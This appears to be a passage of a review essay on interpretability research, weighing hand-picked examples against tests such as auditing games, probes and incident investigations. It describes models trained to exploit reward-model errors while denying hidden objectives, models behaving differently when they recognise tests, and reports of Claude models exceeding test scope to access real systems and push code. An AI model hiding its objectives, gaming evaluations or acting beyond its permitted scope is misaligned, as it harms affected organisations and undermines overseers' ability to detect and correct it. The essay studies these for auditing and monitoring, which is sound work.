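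They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of exercises in subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. There were four types of sentence. For each one, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much every neuron contributed to the choice of verb, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They set the others to their average activation and tested the remaining circuit on 40 new pairs:

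faithfulness = (circuit − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

Each term in the faithfulness formula is the model's margin in favour of the right verb. If the margin is 4 points for the whole model, 0 for a model with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which should give a score near 0 if the circuit is good.

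About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, so the circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had measured them after the MLP layer mixes their outputs. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

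This is a clean experiment, with fixed tasks and new test sentences, and the researchers found the same pattern in two Gemma models. It shows that a few neurons can control a simple grammatical choice, but not that each of them has a meaning anyone could name. Even a circuit as small as 200 neurons could be incomprehensible, so Arora and colleagues' results support Cammarata's proposal to study networks directly more than they support his 90% figure.

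*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) came closer to examining what neurons mean. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a research fellowship at Anthropic, Goodfire's competitor in this field, and published it on 23 November. They looked at the texts that activate a neuron and also used the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's workspace paper to see what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

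One of their examples shows why the definition matters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a mixture of hacking and scripture if judged by the texts that activate it, but its output simply makes the word "John" more likely. The 1% covers only concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without counting as a failure.

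In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which covers uses for safety, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Casper had asked for this kind of comparison with simpler methods, and the result is respectable but not a breakthrough.

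Not everyone has moved towards neurons. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still treated widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle, and built a system of cooperating AI agents to describe neurons with more than one meaning. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Cammarata could call a neuron with one main function and three related ones clean, and they could call it polysemantic.

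### Enthusiasm and reserve

Some of the most excited readers worked at OpenAI. Ball wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that people would remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". According to an observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the praise came mostly from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the work was fine.

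Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. A stricter definition would lower the 90% figure without any change in the model.

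Nanda also raised the concern that, even if every neuron had one meaning, someone could understand each neuron separately and still miss what a combination does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another as more of the network becomes clear, like the entries in a crossword, so understanding the whole may be easier than understanding one part. This is a prediction about unfinished work, and he calls the most optimistic version of it highly speculative.

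Mowshowitz considers the essay important and the work good, provided it checks out, but he thinks the essay is overstated in places. He rejects the idea that researchers went from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like measure. He also distinguishes the claim that more neurons have a central concept than people had thought, which most readers seem to have accepted, from Cammarata's stronger claim that networks work this way almost everywhere.

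The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but questioned how widely its findings apply. People want interpretability largely to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts researchers use to study a neuron, as the BERT study had already shown.

### From 32 billion parameters to trillions

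Cammarata extends his conclusion beyond Qwen3-32B, writing that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He says his team found "similar results" in Kimi K3, a very large open model from Moonshot AI, but he gives no separate percentage or sample for this claim and refers readers to the companion paper for details. The main results in that paper's abstract all come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters.

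He also describes a neuron in an unnamed frontier model that was active mostly on the letters "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Unlike most displayed examples, this one attracted him because it looked like a failure. That makes it more persuasive than a neuron chosen for its clarity, though it is only one neuron.

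The results suggest that newer language models have cleaner neurons, with the share of clean neurons rising from about 70% in GPT-2 XL to about 90% in Qwen3-32B, if the difference in counting is small. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, as in his InceptionV1 experiments. But a model many times larger than Qwen3-32B could also have neurons for concepts that its human judges don't know, and results from two models can't rule that out. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, so a group with enough computing power could draw 500 of its neurons at random and count the clean ones, which outsiders can't do for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

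## Tests in which someone else chose the case

Interpretability researchers can't swap a hard case for an easy one when someone else chooses what they have to explain. This protects against hand-picking even on closed models such as Claude. If the person who chose the case already knows the answer, a persuasive but wrong explanation also counts as a failure.

In an auditing game, one team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it within a time limit. Readers can see how many teams tried and how many failed. This is close to the useful, competitive test that Casper had asked for. The organisers still choose the flaw, though, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

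### The objective that Anthropic planted

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their planted flaw concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot that learned to exploit them would please its scorer at the expense of its users. The team trained a language model to do this in two steps:

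1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these mistakes in its answers and held the rest back.

The model also exploited the held-back mistakes, which only the documents had mentioned. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever it had been taught reward models score highly, not just a list of habits. A user would have seen only the resulting behavior, such as chocolate in an unsuitable recipe.

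Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. None knew about the objective or the training. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 95%. The comparison between the teams also can't isolate what the sparse autoencoder contributed, because the teams that could use it also had the training data, including the invented documents. The organisers would have had to give some teams the data without the autoencoder to separate the two effects.

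The autoencoder helped because a team could see which features were active when the model gave a strange answer, find some that concerned the mistakes of reward models, and search the training data for texts that activated the same features. But Marks and colleagues also tried eight auditing techniques themselves, already knowing the answer, and found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could sometimes turn up similar clues. They could also get the model to reveal its knowledge of reward models by having it write the user's side of a conversation.

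The result is stronger evidence for auditing as a whole than for interpretability. It has one advantage over the Haiku case studies, in which researchers judged for themselves whether a graph was satisfying. The successful auditing teams had to name an objective that other people had chosen beforehand.

### Interpretability tools against plain questioning

Human teams are too expensive for hundreds of games. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent that could question it and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% of the time when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Those rates are low, but researchers can compare later tools against them.

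Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared several techniques for uncovering a model's secrets. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. In one family, the models answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. An automated auditor then tried to guess the secret with the help of each technique. Sparse autoencoders helped, as did an older relative of the Jacobian lens that reads a middle layer as if it were the last. But in at least two of the three families, the auditor did best by writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the internals.

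The largest of these tests is *AuditBench* (2026), in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattering deference to the user. The models don't admit the behaviour when asked directly. An investigator agent examined them with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set showed how much those tools helped.

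Interpretability tools were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies. The most effective of these used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that did well on their own did not make the agent more successful. For example, a tool might list 20 words that include the decisive clue, and the agent might pursue one of the other 19. Hand-picked examples can't expose this problem, because the researcher who picks them already knows which word matters.

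They also found that models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Marks and colleagues had used invented documents in Anthropic's 2025 game, so their teams may have had one of the easier versions of the problem.

All these games use flaws that somebody designed and trained into a model quickly. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training might leave fainter traces, or more of them. Nobody can tell which from planted flaws alone, so success in these games does not predict success on a commercial model.

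### Google DeepMind's negative result

Researchers can also fix the task in advance and compare an interpretability method with the simplest alternative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). The team wanted a detector that would recognise harmful intent in a user's message, including in kinds of message absent from its training examples. Recognising unfamiliar kinds matters because people trying to get round a model's safeguards keep inventing new wording.

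The simple alternative was a linear probe, which the blog Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique". A probe takes the list of activations *x* and calculates

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A score above some threshold counts as harmful. The method needs no dictionary, and a researcher can train a probe in a very short time. Smith and colleagues compared it with detectors built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, using one of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

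| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of message |
| Single best feature | Could not even fit the training examples |
| About 20 features together | Good on familiar kinds of message, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Worse than the same probe on the activations, for unfamiliar kinds |

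The last row suggests that the autoencoder loses information about harmfulness that is present in the model, because a probe on the reconstruction does worse even though it can use every feature in the dictionary at once. The team had trained the autoencoder on general text and tested it on chats, which could explain the loss, but further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe.

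Hand-picked examples could have given the opposite impression, because a feature whose strongest examples are all harmful requests can still be a poor detector of them. The forum critic had made the same argument about Anthropic's code-error feature. The team had invested heavily in autoencoders and so had a reason to want a good result. Its decision to publish a poor one also counts against the suspicion that laboratories report only successes.

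Smith and colleagues also criticised the usual automated interpretability score. It averages over randomly drawn features and gives each the same weight, so a dictionary can score well even if a few features that are active on a large share of tokens make no sense. If 95 of 100 features are clear and each is active on one token in 10,000, while the other five are unclear and each is active on one token in ten, the dictionary scores 95%, yet about 98% of feature activations come from unclear features. They suggested weighting the score by how often each feature is active.

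Their result agreed with *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets. The features occasionally beat ordinary methods on a particular dataset. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset, adding autoencoder features to the options did not consistently improve results, even with few training examples or wrong labels.

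DeepMind's team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They no longer expected the method to transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had put too much effort into it. They had still found it fairly helpful for some tasks, such as spotting faults in datasets, and expected to keep it as one tool among many.

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only be trained to detect something a researcher already has in mind. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in defence of autoencoders. Marks's teams, for example, could not have trained a probe for the planted objective at the start, because they didn't know what it was. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using autoencoder features as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them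 to generate hypotheses. For generating hypotheses, autoencoders should be compared with searching the training data or asking the model a well-chosen series of questions, and those methods also did well in the auditing games.

### DeepMind's pragmatic aims

In December 2025 the team published a broader statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would ground its work in proxy tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Proxy tasks are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the safety problems the team expects to face. One example is detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. If a method fails on the proxy, the team finds out early and can try something else.

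Proxy tasks let researchers count failures, as critics demanded. But the team chooses its own proxies, and it could choose tasks that suit a favourite method or stop reporting those that turn out badly. Harmful intent was a good choice of task because a simple rival method could do better, and it did. A task set by another group would offer more protection against this kind of selection.

Nanda has also lowered expectations of what interpretability can do for safety. According to a course outline by MAIA, the AI alignment group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one defence among several. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that finding no problem in an attribution graph is weak evidence of safety.

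### Interpretability in system cards

One of the case studies that Nanda called influential in his talk came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In tests for harmful behaviour, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to real use, and a model might also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for internal representations of being tested. When they suppressed these representations, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

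This use of interpretability is less exposed to hand-picking than a selection of interesting features, because other people had designed the behavioural tests and the question followed from them. The outcome is also a change in behaviour that anyone can count. But the researchers chose which representations to suppress, and suppressing a direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to tests. A control that suppressed random directions of the same size would distinguish such damage from the effect of the chosen representations.

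Anthropic used a linear probe for the same purpose on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated that the model recognised a test between 8% and 17% of the time. Such a figure covers a whole set of tests rather than one telling transcript.

Its meaning depends on how often the probe is wrong. Suppose that it detects 80% of the cases in which the model recognises a test and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. An observed rate of 8% would then correspond to a true rate of

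(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%

and an observed 17% to a true rate of 16%. If the false-alarm rate were 8%, the lower figure would be compatible with no recognition at all. A probe is also only as good as the examples behind it. Astral Codex Ten's explanation uses cats: researchers who record a model's activations on some texts about cats will miss the contexts they didn't think of, and a model may represent cats as pets differently from cats as a metaphor.

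Anthropic has also developed natural language autoencoders, which don't need a list of concepts. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but Anthropic found on several measures that they became more informative as training went on. It tested this on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

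Many of the published examples come from the pre-release assessment of Opus 4.6. The researchers checked them using other interpretability methods, changing the prompt and inspecting the training data. These checks guard against an individual example being an illusion, but they don't establish how many descriptions of other activations were wrong or empty, because the company picked the examples.

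Outsiders can read a system card but can't rerun the analyses behind it, so they can't tell whether the company left out any that gave no clear result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but it would be easier to rule out if system cards listed the interpretability analyses planned for a model alongside those that gave clear results.

### When an accident sets the case

In the summer of 2026 several of Anthropic's models misbehaved during security tests in ways that affected real organisations. No researcher would have picked these cases to make a method look good. In that respect they are the hardest test of interpretability so far, because nobody planted the behaviour, it arose in a model near the frontier, and the company urgently needed an explanation.

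On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company looked for more. The first search used an AI agent to find suspicious transcripts among about 141,000. It left out a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, which Anthropic noticed only in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

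The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

No interpretability paper has come close to a denominator this large, and Anthropic also reported that its first attempt failed. The search may still have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that catches only half of incidents would also find all four about 6% of the time. Claude also judged the behaviour of other Claude models, and may share blind spots with them.

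To explain the incidents, researchers relied heavily on methods that need no access to a model's internals. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes them reading the models' written reasoning, questioning the models afterwards, and resampling. Resampling means restarting a run from a chosen point in a simulated environment to see whether the same thing happens. The researchers could change a detail before restarting, so resampling works as a controlled experiment.

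In reruns of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model took the information its tools returned as a sign of a real system 1% of the time, called it simulated 72% of the time, and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same information in isolation judged 79% of it to be real. This shows that the model could recognise the signs of a real system, but something about the task in progress kept it from doing so. When the researchers stated directly that the actions affected the real internet, the model took the harmful action in none of the reruns.

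| What Mythos 5 was shown | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool results during the task | Judged real 1% of the time |
| The same results without the task | Judged real 79% of the time |
| The unmodified transcript | Acknowledged possible real harm in 10% of reruns |
| A transcript with stronger evidence of a real environment | Acknowledged possible real harm in 17% of reruns |
| A direct statement that the internet was real | Harmful action in 0% of reruns |

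Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it is dealing with real systems, and to recklessness in pursuit of a goal. It examined the training environments but found no definitive root cause. Anthropic had already named much the same two problems, along with a failure of operational security, in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), published on 31 August while the in-depth analysis was still under way. The figures above support that early diagnosis, but investigators who begin with a diagnosis tend to design experiments around it, so METR's independent investigation is a useful check.

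A separate incident occurred during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs (21%). That is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35% under the same conditions. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and also covered the other eight, and AISI published its own report alongside Anthropic's.

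Here the outside body chose the test, counted the runs and disclosed the failures before the company explained them. The arrangement also brought out a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why newer models behaved better, although both agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise that they are being tested.

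Behaviour alone can't easily show whether the newer models are better trained or recognise that they are being tested, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test. A reliable way to detect whether a model internally represents the situation as a test could. If suppressing that representation didn't change the newer models' behaviour, and suppressing random directions didn't either, the case for better training would be much stronger. This would also be a test that interpretability researchers had not picked for themselves, on a question that two informed groups have answered differently.

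### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Even when an accident determines which case is studied, the company usually decides what to publish about it. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside assessors to work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its own platform to analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

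Apollo's terms do the most to prevent selective reporting. It has named in advance four claims it will assess, including that training did not reward subversion and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect subversion. Its reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals affect what readers can judge.

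In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The difference matters in practice for interpretability, because if assessors can analyse only the checkpoints a company selects, the company chooses the set of cases over which their results are counted.

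### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to that programme. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

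Two kinds of applied work now take priority: monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples of his team's recent work on root causes.

People currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons. Lindsey worries that this will stop working as more of the reasoning happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The argument for monitoring activations is that people will have to read them if the written reasoning becomes less informative.

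In arguing for root-cause work, he says the incidents have created a need for investigations that the public can follow. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision. Interpretability seems well suited to finding out both.

These reasons concern what safety work needs now, not whether the published examples were representative, which was the critics' question. A team that believed all its earlier examples were typical could have made the same decision for the same reasons, so the decision is not an admission of hand-picking. DeepMind's change came closer to a concession, because a simple probe had beaten the team's preferred method on a task the team had set in advance. Even that concession was about usefulness, Casper's main complaint, and not about how anyone had chosen examples.

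The new work will make it harder to hand-pick examples in one respect. A monitor has to run on whatever a model does, so its users will soon learn how often it fails. If a monitor that raised false alarms on only one transcript in a thousand had read all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search, it would have flagged about 481,000 of them by mistake, and it would still have needed to catch the four known serious incidents. Lindsey writes of the need to evaluate, improve and deploy monitors that read activations. The most useful result would be published rates of false alarms and misses.

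Root-cause work gives less protection against hand-picking. The incident determines which transcript is studied, but investigators still choose which tokens, layers and features to show, and they already know the outcome. The reruns of the Mythos 5 incident avoided much of this problem because investigators predicted that a change to the transcript would alter the behaviour, then counted how often it did. Researchers could test an explanation based on a model's internals in the same way, by naming the representation they hold responsible, suppressing it in fresh reruns, and suppressing random directions for comparison.
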